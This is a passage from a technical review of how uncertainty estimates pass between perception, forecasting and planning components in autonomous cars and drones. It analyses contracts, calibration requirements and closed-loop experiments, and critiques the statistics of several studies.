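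The tests with replaced parts have a similar problem. One gave the pipeline a manoeuvre that was wrong two-thirds of the time, which shows the harm of false information but not what would happen if the tracker passed on only the most likely manoeuvre. The result for near-perfect measurements is hard to interpret, because better measurements should reduce the real position error as well as the reported one. Xu and colleagues attribute the five collisions to underestimated risk and more aggressive driving.

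The decision step also discards alternatives. Suppose the other vehicle has a 55% chance of going straight, with a collision risk of 0.5%, and a 45% chance of turning left, with a collision risk of 60%. The overall risk is 0.55 × 0.005 + 0.45 × 0.60, or about 27%. The software evaluates only the more likely manoeuvre, calculates a risk below 1% and lets the car use the whole lane.

Xu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a weighted sum can underestimate the risk from an unlikely but dangerous manoeuvre. They add that the tracker's covariance grows when the manoeuvres have similar probabilities, which makes the car more cautious. But the formula adds covariance only when the filters' estimates of the vehicle's current state differ. Before the vehicle starts to turn, their estimates of its position and speed may be nearly the same even though its future path is still uncertain.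 A safer rule would compare the weighted sum with the threshold, or check every manoeuvre above some minimum probability.

### Choosing a method when computing time is limited

Suppose a forecaster takes 4 milliseconds per run, so that it can run 12 times in sequence in a 50-millisecond cycle. For a state of four numbers, such as two coordinates, heading and speed, the unscented transform needs nine runs, which fit in the cycle. Treating three possible manoeuvres separately raises this to 27 runs, or 108 milliseconds, and 160 samples would take 640 milliseconds. A graphics processor can handle many runs in parallel, so the real times may be much shorter, but memory use still increases.

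| Method | Work in each cycle | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised covariance | One run and its slopes | Smooth functions and small uncertainties | Misses curves and thresholds |
| Unscented transform | 2N + 1 runs for N inputs | Curved functions with few inputs | Merges separate alternatives |
| Monte Carlo sampling | One run per sample | Outputs of any shape, and offline checks of faster methods | Misses rare events |
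| Bayesian components | Samples × ensemble members | Uncertainty in the networks themselves | Spread that later components never trained on |
| Mixtures | One calculation per alternative | A few distinct manoeuvres | Too many combinations |
| Conformal prediction | Almost none after calibration | A stated coverage in stable conditions | Distribution shift |
| Networks with uncertainty as input | Usually one run | Large networks with little time per cycle | Unfamiliar input uncertainty |

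Engineers can combine these methods, as Xu and colleagues do with separate manoeuvres and sigma points. This is fast enough for real-time use when there are few manoeuvres and the vehicle models are simple. If the receiver is a large network, it is usually better to train it on realistic uncertain inputs and apply conformal calibration to its output. Monte Carlo sampling remains useful during development, when there is time for thousands of runs to check whether a faster method gives the right spread.

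Following *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, a car could also use linearised covariance for every object and add sampling only for the few where resolving the uncertainty might change its path. The linearised estimate must then be reliable enough to select the right objects. If it assigns almost no uncertainty to a half-hidden pedestrian, the car will not use sampling for her.

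## Setting requirements on the uncertainty a component passes on

A team building a pedestrian detector needs to know how accurate the detector's confidence scores have to be, since no team can achieve perfect calibration. The required accuracy depends on what the whole vehicle must achieve and on how the next component uses the scores. For example, a planner that brakes for anything scored above 0.1 can tolerate large errors in the scores of obvious pedestrians, but a tracker that combines scores from frame to frame may not be able to.

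### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract pairs assumptions about a component's inputs and surroundings with guarantees about its output. The guarantees must hold whenever the assumptions do. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) compares it to a datasheet, in which a supplier promises performance only under certain operating conditions. Perception and planning are compatible if perception guarantees everything that planning assumes.

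Suppose a planner always leaves 2.5 metres between the car's path and a pedestrian's estimated position, and the car must never come within 1 metre of her. If perception misplaces her by e metres, the real gap may be as small as 2.5 − e metres, so perception must guarantee that e never exceeds 1.5. This calculation is an example of a quotient, which derives the contract of a missing component from the system's contract and the contracts of the other components. *Pacti* (2023) presents software that computes quotients and can handle this example because the constraints are linear inequalities.

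Contracts could also reduce the verification needed after a component is retrained. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that engineers may not need to verify the whole system again if they can show that the new version meets the same contract and interface obligations. This works only if the contract covers everything the next component relies on, including what the scores mean, which the requirements on the stop-sign recogniser did not specify.

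### From a system limit to a limit on miscalibration

Few learned components can guarantee that an error never exceeds 1.5 metres. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, therefore start from a probabilistic requirement on the whole system. The researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, NVIDIA and Boeing, extended the analysis in January 2026. Their system requirement is:

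P(C(u) > c) < α

Here u is the system's action, C(u) is the cost of that action, c is the highest acceptable cost, and α is the highest acceptable probability of exceeding it. They observe that a component which acts on an uncertainty estimate assumes that the estimate is well calibrated. The component upstream must therefore guarantee this to some degree, and the system requirement determines the degree:

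P(C(u) > c) = Σ_z P(z) Σ_l P(C(u) > c | l, z) P(l | z) < α

- z is the type of scenario, such as whether another vehicle is near or far, and P(z) is how often it occurs.
- l summarises the uncertainty that the upstream component reported and the error it made. It can be a pair, such as "uncertainty 0.3, large error", or a single number, such as the calibration error.
- P(C(u) > c | l, z) is how often the rest of the system fails for that combination. Engineers estimate it from tests.
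- P(l | z) is how often the upstream component produces each value of l. This is the quantity that the requirement limits.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is only one type of scenario, and the system fails in 2% of cases where the detector is well calibrated and in 30% of cases where it is badly calibrated. The limit α is 5%. If b is the share of badly calibrated cases, the requirement is 0.02(1 − b) + 0.30b < 0.05, so b must stay below 0.03/0.28, or about 11%. If the downstream component fails in only 10% of badly calibrated cases, b can rise to 0.03/0.08, or 37.5%. The developers can either calibrate the detector better or make the downstream component less sensitive to the detector's mistakes. If the system failed in 6% of well-calibrated cases, better calibration alone could not bring it within the limit.

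With several types of scenario, the formula gives an average, which can hide poor performance in one of them. The numbers in this table are also invented:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving | 90% | 10% |
| Badly calibrated cases | 10% | 30% |
| Failures when well calibrated | 2% | 5% |
| Failures when badly calibrated | 10% | 60% |
| All failures | 2.8% | 21.5% |

The overall failure rate is 4.7%, which meets the 5% limit, although the system fails in more than a fifth of cases at night. If the share of night driving rises to 20%, the overall rate becomes 6.5% and exceeds the limit, even though no component has changed. Setting a separate α for each type of scenario avoids both problems.

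### How a tracker magnifies miscalibration

A tracker combines detections over time to decide whether an object exists. In the simplest version, it multiplies the odds that the object exists by s/(1 − s) at each frame, where s is the detector's score. The object database in the stop-sign example used this rule.

Suppose the detector reports 0.8 for objects when 0.6 would be right. The tracker then multiplies the odds by 4 in each frame instead of 1.5. Starting from even odds and treating the frames as independent, it reaches these beliefs:

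| Frames | Belief with the correct score, 0.6 | Belief with the reported score, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.985 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.999 |

After five frames, about 12 in 100 such objects do not exist, but the tracker's belief implies only 1 in 1,000. Its belief also passes 99% after 4 frames instead of 12. If the frames are not independent, the gap is larger, because the correct belief grows more slowly than in the middle column.

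This tracker can also go wrong when the scores are calibrated. The ratio s/(1 − s) measures the strength of the evidence only if half of all detections are real. If 80% of them are real, a score of 0.8 is no evidence either way, but the tracker multiplies the odds by 4 in every frame.

A tracker can avoid both mistakes by learning from past data how strong the evidence is. Suppose the data contain 1,000 real and 1,000 false detections, and a score near 0.8 occurs 150 times among the real ones and 100 times among the false ones. The tracker should then multiply the odds that the detection is real by 150/100, or 1.5, even though the detector reported 0.8. Retraining the detector can make this ratio wrong.

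### The runway detector

Deglurkar and colleagues compared trackers of both kinds in a system that warns landing pilots of vehicles on the runway. A learned detector draws a box around each vehicle in images from cameras on a Boeing aircraft and gives each box a confidence score. The tracker turns these detections into tracks, each with a probability that the object exists.

The Naive tracker uses the ratio s/(1 − s). The Histogram tracker learns the ratio from past data, using the mean and variance of recent scores instead of a single score. The Regression tracker puts the same mean and variance into linear models.

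The tracker fails if its probability differs from the truth by more than 0.4, which means giving a real vehicle a probability below 0.6 or a non-existent one a probability above 0.4. The data came from 12 test conditions, each a landing scenario lasting several minutes. The researchers computed the detector's calibration error for every track, grouped the tracks by that error into bins 0.1 wide, and counted the failures in each bin.

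Failures became more common as calibration error increased, most sharply for the Naive tracker. A system with this tracker therefore needs a better-calibrated detector than a system with the Regression or Histogram tracker. Deglurkar and colleagues conclude that testing a component's calibration in isolation is not enough, because a better tracker can compensate for worse-calibrated scores.

Their calibration error differs from the usual ECE because they compute it separately for each track. If every detection in a track is of a real vehicle, the observed accuracy is 100%, so a constant score of 0.6 gives an error of 0.4. Even a perfectly calibrated detector would produce such tracks. Of every ten objects it scores 0.6, six would be real, with an error of 0.4, and four would be false, with an error of 0.6. The measure therefore penalises justified doubt as well as miscalibration. A low ECE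 over the whole test set does not show that a detector meets the requirement, so the team has to measure how the errors are distributed across tracks.

The cost also gives a missed vehicle and a false alarm equal weight. A designer who considers a missed vehicle worse would need to count the two kinds of failure separately and set a limit for each.

### The driving pipeline

The other case study uses the forecasting network Trajectron++, a planner that picks the best-scoring path from several candidates, and a controller that refines it. The 12,452 data points come from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded driving. The network forecasts the path of the nearest road user and outputs an uncertainty between 0 and 1.

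The researchers kept each forecast fixed and ran the planner and controller with a range of uncertainty values. They grouped the results by whether the forecast error was above or below a threshold, and by whether the other road user was more or less than 5 metres away. A run counted as a failure if its cost was more than 0.02 above that of the same system given the road user's actual future path.

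They used two measures of cost. The safety cost depends only on the smallest distance between the car and any other road user. The holistic cost also includes progress towards the goal, position and heading in the lane, and control effort.

One planner keeps further away from the other road user as uncertainty rises. At high uncertainty, it failed less often under the safety cost but more often under the holistic cost. If the engineer derived the requirement from the safety cost alone, a forecaster could comply more easily by always reporting high uncertainty. Limits on both costs would make this harder, because constant reports of high uncertainty would make the car drive badly.

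The other planner favours keeping to its lane. It generally did best at an uncertainty of about 0.5 and worse at either extreme, largely because of its formula. As printed in the 2024 version, the formula multiplies the penalties for collision and for missing the goal by the uncertainty σ, and divides the lane and control penalties by 1 − σ. The weight of collisions relative to lane-keeping is therefore σ(1 − σ), which is 0 when σ is 0, peaks at 0.25 when σ is 0.5, and falls back towards 0 as σ approaches 1. When the reported uncertainty is 0, the planner ignores the forecast collision, which is the opposite of what a designer would want.

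Deglurkar and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of function matters greatly. The result shows that varying the uncertainty can expose a faulty planner, which no test of the forecaster alone could do, but it is not evidence that moderate uncertainty helps a car drive.

### Whether using uncertainty made the systems more robust

Deglurkar and colleagues also measured how much disturbance each system could tolerate. For the runway system, they made the images brighter or darker and calculated the share of brightness changes for which the average cost stayed below a limit. They included a baseline tracker that ignores the detector's scores. Higher shares mean greater robustness:

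| Tracker | Misses | False positives | Position accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, ignores scores | 93% | 80% | 0% |
| Naive | 22% | 0% | 32% |
| Regression | 77% | 56% | 22% |
| Histogram | 82% | 17% | 19% |

The baseline was the most robust on misses and false positives, the two measures that matter most for a warning system. At normal brightness, the Histogram tracker had a slightly lower miss rate than the baseline (0.204 against 0.217) but a higher false-positive rate (0.079 against 0.048). The researchers suggest that changes in brightness made the detector miss real vehicles or detect ones that weren't there, and that no tracker could do much to correct these errors.

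Some of these percentages could change with more measurements or a slightly different limit. The Naive tracker's robustness score is zero, even though its false-positive rate at normal brightness was 0.032, well below the limit of 0.11. A brightness level counts only if a curve fitted to the measurements is below the limit with 90% probability. The researchers measured only 11 levels, so the zero may be due more to an uncertain fit than to a weak tracker. The baseline's zero for position accuracy depends on where the researchers set the limit, since its cost at normal brightness was 0.395, just above the limit of 0.39.

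These results also show that the calibration requirement does not cover missed vehicles. A vehicle that the detector never marks has no score and forms no track, so the calibration error does not count it. A runway system therefore needs a separate limit on missed vehicles, however well calibrated the detector is.

In the driving study, the disturbance was an error in the other road user's latest recorded acceleration and steering rate. Both lane-keeping designs stayed within the holistic cost limit for every disturbance tested, while the planner that ignored uncertainty did so for 9%. Under the safety cost, both designs exceeded the limit for every disturbance, while that planner stayed within it for about 4%. The most robust design on safety, one of the two that kept further away from the other road user, stayed within the limit for only 7%. Without any disturbance, the average safety costs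 of the best and worst designs differed by about 0.11, or 11 centimetres if the cost is in metres. Because the ranking can reverse with the choice of cost, an engineer has to choose the cost before comparing the designs' robustness.

### Limits of the derived requirement

The requirement is only as reliable as the data used to set it. If none of the test landings took place in fog, the estimated failure rates do not apply in fog. The data must also reflect how often each type of scenario occurs, as the example with more night driving illustrates.

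Sorting cases into wide bins hides differences between them, since errors of 0.06 and 0.14 both round to 0.1, but narrow bins contain too few cases to estimate failure rates precisely. Suppose the 30% failure rate in the invented example came from 6 failures in 20 tracks. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 51%, which would cut the allowed share of badly calibrated cases from 11% to about 6%. Tracks from the same landing also share the weather and the runway, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tracks. Deglurkar and colleagues use the measured rates without a margin for this uncertainty and leave a more rigorous statistical treatment to future work.

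The analysis also assumes that each component is deterministic and has no memory. Dropout sampling is deterministic only if the software fixes its random choices. A tracker has memory, so the researchers treat its whole sequence of detections as a single input.

The most restrictive assumption for a vehicle is that information flows only one way. The planner's actions can change how often the detector is badly calibrated, so a requirement derived from recordings may no longer keep the system within its limit. Deglurkar and colleagues list the one-way assumption as a limitation and plan to study systems with feedback.

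### Other ways to specify learned perception

Before this study, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) proposed deriving limits on uncertainty from system risk in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*. Their bounds on detection uncertainty would vary with the driving scenario and keep the crash risk reasonable. Deglurkar and colleagues add a way to calculate such a bound from data.

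In *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) avoid the one-way assumption by simulating the complete system with feedback. They describe perception with a few numbers and search for all combinations that keep the probability of failure below a limit, with a stated confidence. For an aircraft collision avoidance system, the numbers were the camera's field of view and two values describing how detection probability falls with distance. Simulating 10,000 encounters for every combination on their grid would take about 35 million simulations. Their search needs far fewer because it also uses each result as evidence about similar combinations.

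The resulting requirements concern how often the detector finds an aircraft, not whether its confidence scores are right. An engineer could add calibration error to the requirements, but would then need a realistic model of how the scores go wrong. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) has a similar limit. It calculates the probability that a car meets a safety specification from a confusion matrix, which records how often a classifier mistakes each class for another. The matrix averages over confidence levels, so it does not distinguish a doubtful "pedestrian" from a confident one.

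Writing probabilistic requirements in a formal language is already practical. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) reports that its software could express all 21 requirements that an industrial partner supplied for an aircraft perception system, 19 of them probabilistic. *ScenicProver* (2025) defines contracts for systems with learned components, and also defines the probability that a simulated run satisfies them. Both provide notation for a limit such as "at most 11% badly calibrated cases", but the engineer still has to derive the percentage.

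A perception contract instead specifies a set of allowed outputs for each true state of the world. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) gives two conditions. Conformance means the component's real outputs always fall inside the set. Correctness means the system stays safe for every output in the set. If both hold, the system is safe even when the component's outputs depend on each other from frame to frame, because the argument does not multiply probabilities.

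Nobody can prove perfect conformance for a large neural network, so engineers estimate it from samples. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, to choose the number of samples. An engineer needs about 600 independent samples to be 95% confident that the true conformance rate is no more than 5 percentage points below the measured one. Engineers could use the same calculation to add the missing margin to each bin in the runway study.

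Miao and colleagues also reversed a contract to find which true states could have produced a given camera estimate. They tested this in simulation on 45 cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had violated safety. Acting on the riskiest of these states kept the car safe in 33 scenarios. They attribute the 12 failures to imperfect conformance, meaning that the states given by the reversed contract, which they had learned from data, did not always include the true one.

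## Closed-loop tests of whether passing uncertainty on helps

A detector's scores can meet every calibration limit without improving how the car drives. Finding out whether they help requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it observes next. Much of the published evidence comes from open-loop tests, in which the software receives recorded data, proposes a path and is evaluated on that path alone. It then receives the next moment of the recording, regardless of where its path would have led.

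### Why open-loop tests hide the effect

Shah and colleagues point out that an open-loop test returns the car to its recorded position at every step, so a planning decision cannot affect later steps. Suppose an overconfident forecast makes each plan drift 5 centimetres towards a row of parked cars. An open-loop test records a 5-centimetre error each time. In a closed-loop test, the car starts each plan where the last one left it, and after 20 uncorrected plans it is a metre off course.

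Open-loop tests can also hide benefits, such as the clearer view a car may get by slowing down for a figure it is unsure about. If the human driver in the recording kept going at full speed, the test even counts the slower path as an error. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop measures often penalise valid alternatives and that other road users in a recording do not react to what the tested car does.

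NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, reduces some of these problems by scoring a four-second plan on collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort, rather than on its distance from the human driver's path. But according to *LaWanle* (2026), a model tested on NAVSIM never sees a view that its own plan produced.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published open-loop scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short simulated routes. Across seven systems, distance from the human path had no significant correlation with the closed-loop driving score. Across eight systems, the NAVSIM score correlated much more strongly with it (rank correlation 0.90) but still misordered some systems. For example, SafeDrive scored higher than Hydra-NeXt on NAVSIM (91.6 to 88.6) but lower in closed loop (66.8 to 73.9).

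That reversal matters here because passing on uncertainty often makes a car more cautious. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight on NAVSIM, and Wang and colleagues attribute its fall to closed-loop penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation is doubtful, because they also state that the protocol behind these figures reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. The eight systems differ in many other ways that could explain the change.

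Open-loop and closed-loop results can also disagree within a single system. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved stages of a driving network's training and found that better open-loop collision scores went with worse closed-loop driving, possibly because the recorded road users could not react. However, *UnsDrive* (2026), which adds an uncertainty-aware step for choosing between paths in mines and other unstructured places, reports consistent gains in both kinds of test.

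Forecast accuracy can also be a misleading guide to closed-loop performance. *Same World, Different Knowledge* (2026) tested a learned model of a vehicle's motion after giving it wrong values for mass and thrust. Errors in one direction led to a lower median prediction error than errors in the other, but also to a lower success rate in closed loop.

Feedback also changes how much uncertainty a planner should allow for. Suppose each step adds an independent position error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. After 25 uncorrected steps, the standard deviation of the accumulated error is 0.5 metres. If the controller removes half of the accumulated error at each step, the standard deviation levels off at about 0.12 metres. *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) warns that planning with the uncorrected figure would prevent fast driving and driving in tight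 spaces. It instead includes hand-tuned corrections in the calculation, which it describes as a heuristic.

### The 2022 drone experiment

Arnez and colleagues ran an early closed-loop test of a pipeline in which both learned components estimated their uncertainty. A simulated drone had to fly through eight gates arranged in a circle of radius 8 metres. They made 12 tracks by moving the gates at random. On the six easier tracks, gates moved up to 1 metre inwards or outwards and up to 2 metres in height. On the six harder ones, the limits were 1.5 and 3 metres. Each of five versions of the pipeline flew every track three times, so each average in the table covers 18 flights.

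| Perception | Samples passed on | Controller | ECE | Gates, easier tracks | Gates, harder tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout encoder | 32 | Ensemble of five | 0.0070 | 19.77 | 9.22 |
| Ordinary encoder | 32 | Ensemble of five | 0.0013 | 17.67 | 6.00 |
| Ordinary encoder | 1 | Ensemble of five | 0.0014 | 17.33 | 4.00 |
| Ordinary encoder | 32 | Single, without variance output | 0.0571 | 8.33 | 5.00 |
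| Ordinary encoder | 1 | Single, with variance output | 0.0005 | 15.16 | 4.38 |

The fully Bayesian version, with a dropout encoder and an ensemble, passed the most gates at both levels. Its calibration error was nevertheless worse than that of three other versions. The best-calibrated version passed fewer than half as many gates on the harder tracks. The researchers measured calibration on recorded images, so this is another case of an open-loop measure failing to predict closed-loop performance. (Their text names the version with one sample and an ensemble as the worst calibrated, but their table gives by far the highest error to the version whose controller has no variance output.)

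Arnez and colleagues give no error bars. On the harder tracks, the fully Bayesian version passed about 166 gates in total and the next best about 108. Three flights that each passed 19 or 20 more gates than usual would produce that gap. The researchers write that the difference from the other models is not significant, and wonder whether the whole pipeline needs uncertainty estimates.

The design also does not show what caused the improvement. Only the mean velocity commands reached the drone, so it could not slow down or look around when the pipeline's uncertainty was high. Any benefit came either from averaging many commands or from the encoder itself, since training with dropout can make a network better at handling new images. Flying the same encoder with dropout switched off would have separated these explanations.

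A narrower and more informative comparison is between two versions that share the ordinary encoder and the ensemble, and differ only in whether the controllers receive 32 samples of the encoder's output or one. Passing on 32 samples made little difference on the easier tracks but raised the average from 4 gates to 6 on the harder ones. Even here, the baseline may be too weak, because a single random sample is noisier than the encoder's mean, which an engineer who ignored uncertainty would normally pass on.

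### Two forecasters with the same planner

Shah and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and Toyota Research Institute, compared two forecasting networks in a much larger simulation. Trajectron++ receives each road user's position and motion. HAICU has the same basic design but also receives the class probabilities. Both were trained on a dataset that includes these probabilities. A third forecaster, which was not trained, used a constant velocity for each road user and gave every forecast position a standard deviation of 0.14 metres.

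All three supplied the same planner, which plans several seconds ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The planner draws an ellipse around each forecast position, sized to contain the other vehicle's centre with a chosen probability p. It then enlarges the ellipse by the size of both vehicles and keeps the car's centre outside it. If the forecast has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the ellipse is a circle with radius σ√(−2 ln(1 − p)), or 2.45σ for a probability of 95%. If σ is too small, the car is at greater risk of a collision, and if it is too large, the planner avoids road that the car could safely use.

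The tests used scenarios from nuPlan, a driving benchmark, with simulated road users who react to the car. The table gives the nuPlan results, with standard errors where the paper reports them. Position error is the average distance from the true path to the best of five sampled forecasts. Negative log-likelihood is high when a forecast assigns low probability to what happened.

| | HAICU | Trajectron++ | Constant velocity |
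|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score, planning 3 s ahead | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.04 |
| Driving score, planning 8 s ahead | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| Progress, 8 s | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 0.43 ± 0.11 | 0.77 ± 0.07 |
| Time to collision, 8 s | 2.52 ± 0.65 s | 1.19 ± 0.40 s | 1.69 ± 0.75 s |
| Position error, 8 s | 5.70 ± 0.12 m | 4.71 ± 0.09 m | 3.87 ± 0.08 m |
| Negative log-likelihood, 8 s | 1.95 ± 0.05 | 3.29 ± 0.07 | 1,720 ± 52 |
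| ECE, 3 s | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ECE, 8 s | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Over 8 seconds, HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ is 0.24, more than three times the combined standard error of about 0.07. Its lead over constant velocity is 0.07, only slightly more than the combined standard error of 0.06, so chance could explain it. Over 3 seconds, chance could explain both leads. These calculations treat the results as independent, but every forecaster was tested on the same scenarios, so comparing them scenario by scenario could have given a more precise answer.

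#### What the gain can be credited to

nuPlan supplies no class probabilities. HAICU therefore had no real class uncertainty to pass on during the test, and its lead over Trajectron++ cannot be evidence that doing so helped. It may have learned better habits from uncertain examples in training, or its training may simply have turned out better. The paper gives results for one trained version of each network, which is too few to tell. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the missing probabilities and propose adding a perception system that would supply them.

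They attribute HAICU's success to better calibration, but the ECE figures do not support this. HAICU ties with Trajectron++ over 8 seconds and is slightly worse over 3. Their argument relies instead on negative log-likelihood and on entropy, which measures how spread out a forecast is. Neither measures calibration alone, since a narrow forecast has low entropy even if it is wrong.

The paper also concludes that the quality of the forecast distribution predicts planning performance better than point accuracy does. This fits the comparison between the two networks but not the results for the third forecaster, constant velocity, which has by far the worst log-likelihood yet leads to better driving than Trajectron++ over 8 seconds.

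A simpler explanation is that Trajectron++'s forecasts block too much of the road. Their average entropy over 8 seconds corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 metres, compared with 0.95 metres for HAICU. At a probability of 95%, the planner would keep nearly 6 metres away from each forecast position, before allowing for the size of the vehicles. Progress over 8 seconds rises as the forecasts get narrower, but another experiment in the paper shows that width cannot be the whole explanation.

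#### Scaling the uncertainty

In that experiment, Shah and colleagues left each forecast position unchanged and multiplied its covariance by a fixed factor (a factor of 4 doubles the standard deviation) before passing it to the planner.

| Factor | HAICU | Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.76 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.06 |
| 1/3 | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.05 |
| 1/2 | 0.71 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.06 |
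| 2 | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.64 ± 0.05 | 0.51 ± 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.66 ± 0.05 | 0.43 ± 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.04 |

Scores fall for both networks as the planner receives larger uncertainties. This is the paper's best evidence that uncertainty affects driving, because only the uncertainty changes. Halving the standard deviation of Trajectron++'s forecasts barely improves its score, which suggests that many of them are in the wrong place and not just too wide.

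Smaller differences in the table mean little. The paper describes HAICU as doing best at a factor of 1/3, but it does better there than with unscaled forecasts by less than one standard error. The paper also calls Trajectron++'s response erratic, although its driving score declines about as steadily as HAICU's. With a factor of 1, HAICU scores 0.73, while the main experiment gave 0.79 over 8 seconds and 0.72 over 3. The paper does not say which horizon the scaling test used. If it was 8 seconds, two runs of the same setup differ by nearly as much as HAICU's lead over constant velocity.

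### Other recent experiments

The clearest positive result comes from a drone that uses its camera to work out where it is. In *SCREP* (2025), a network estimates the three-dimensional location of points in the image and how uncertain each estimate is, and the planner turns the camera towards points with low uncertainty. Compared with an otherwise identical planner that gives every point equal weight, this reduced the error in the drone's estimated position by 4.9% and the error in its orientation by 38.6%. The improvement in position was small but probably real, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.27 to 1.84 centimetres. These results don't show how many crashes the drone would avoid.

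*Perception-Aware Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight* (2026) measured the success of three ways of planning a path that keeps the drone's position estimate reliable, using simulated closed-loop flights. Only the planner that directly minimised position uncertainty succeeded in all 20 flights, and its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty came from a Kalman filter, a standard tracking calculation, so the result provides little evidence about estimates from learned components.

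Valuev, Zhura and colleagues (2026), in *DroneDiffusion*, gave a drone's planner a map of where glare or reflections made the camera unreliable. Average reliability along the planned paths was 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a planner that considered only geometry. This shows that the planner followed the map, but not that the map made flight safer. They also report that collisions fell from 14.7% to 7.8%, but this came from a separate step that steers paths away from obstacles.

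In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) placed a simulated robot among recorded pedestrians in 268 scenarios. They retrained existing forecasters with a loss that rewards calibration and report that the robot's planning improved. However, their loss also penalises errors in the forecast position, so the retrained networks may differ in accuracy as well as calibration.

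Their planner can also require less distance from a pedestrian when the forecast is more uncertain. It limits the probability that the pedestrian is inside a small safety zone around the robot. Suppose the zone has a radius of 0.6 metres and the limit is 5%. With a forecast standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the robot must stay 0.8 metres from the pedestrian's expected position. The required distance peaks at 1.6 metres, when the standard deviation is 1.15 metres. When the standard deviation reaches 1.9 metres, the constraint disappears, because the forecast is so spread out that the probability of finding the pedestrian in any one zone of that size is below 5%. Only a fixed minimum distance and a term in the planner's cost function then keep the robot away. In the planner of Shah and colleagues, the required distance keeps growing with the standard deviation, so the same uncertain forecast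 could make one vehicle back off and let another come closer.

Passing uncertainty on does not always help. In the runway study by Deglurkar and colleagues, the tracker that ignored confidence scores was more robust on misses and false alarms than the ones that used them. *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) found in an open-loop test that earlier ways of passing map uncertainty to the DenseTNT forecaster generally made its forecasts worse than not passing it. The paper's own method, which controls when the forecaster uses the uncertainty, improved nearly every combination of mapping and forecasting networks, so the harm seems to come from how the forecaster used the uncertainty.

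### Whether end-to-end training removes the problem

One objection to all this work is that it addresses an outdated design. If developers train perception, prediction and planning as one network, there is no message between components in which uncertainty can be lost. The network passes on thousands of internal values, and training can make it preserve whatever information about uncertainty improves its driving.

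An end-to-end driving network may not learn to account for uncertainty. Developers usually train these networks to imitate human paths, and a network can do that well on ordinary roads without learning how to behave when its view is poor. *SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls current end-to-end systems "uncertainty-blind" and reports high calibration errors for them. Its method and a similar one called UncAD both add an explicit uncertainty estimate to an end-to-end network, so their experiments test whether the original network lacked useful information about uncertainty.

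#### UncAD

*UncAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) estimates uncertainty in the map that its network builds from camera images. For every point on a road edge or lane line, the network outputs a position and a spread. Later layers receive both as inputs for forecasting the motion of other vehicles and proposing paths. A final step rejects paths that run through areas where the road edge might be.

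They added these parts one at a time to a network called VAD, using recorded data from nuScenes. The last column shows how often the planned path put a corner of the car outside the drivable area.

| Version | Collisions | Off the drivable area |
|---|---|---|
| Original VAD | 0.23% | 1.39% |
| Estimates map uncertainty | 0.25% | 1.01% |
| Also uses it to forecast and plan | 0.19% | 1.06% |
| Also rejects paths that may hit road users | 0.18% | 1.06% |
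| Also rejects paths near uncertain edges | 0.17% | 0.80% |

The paper's main result is a reduction in collisions of up to 26%. Collisions rose slightly when the network only estimated uncertainty. They fell when it also used the uncertainty in planning, but that version was also the first to propose several paths for each driving command, which could help even without uncertainty. The last step reduced departures from the road by a quarter, but it may also have added an ordinary check of the distance to the road edge, since Yang and colleagues describe the previous version as checking only for other road users. The figures have no error bars, and the car never drove any of the planned paths.

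#### SUPER-AD

Ryu and colleagues instead estimate uncertainty for every pixel of an overhead map. For each class, such as road or pavement, the network outputs a raw score and a standard deviation. The software draws several sets of random scores from these values, converts each set into probabilities and averages them. If there are only two classes and the raw score for road is 2 higher than the other, the probability of road is 88%. If that difference has a standard deviation of 3, the average probability falls to about 72%.

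The software adds up the probabilities of the drivable classes to get p and calculates a safety score for the pixel:

S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

H is the entropy of p, which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches 1 when p is 0.5. A pixel with p = 0.9 has an H of 0.47 and a safety score of 0.71, while a pixel with p = 0.6 has a safety score of 0.50. The lowest-scoring pixel on a path determines the path's score.

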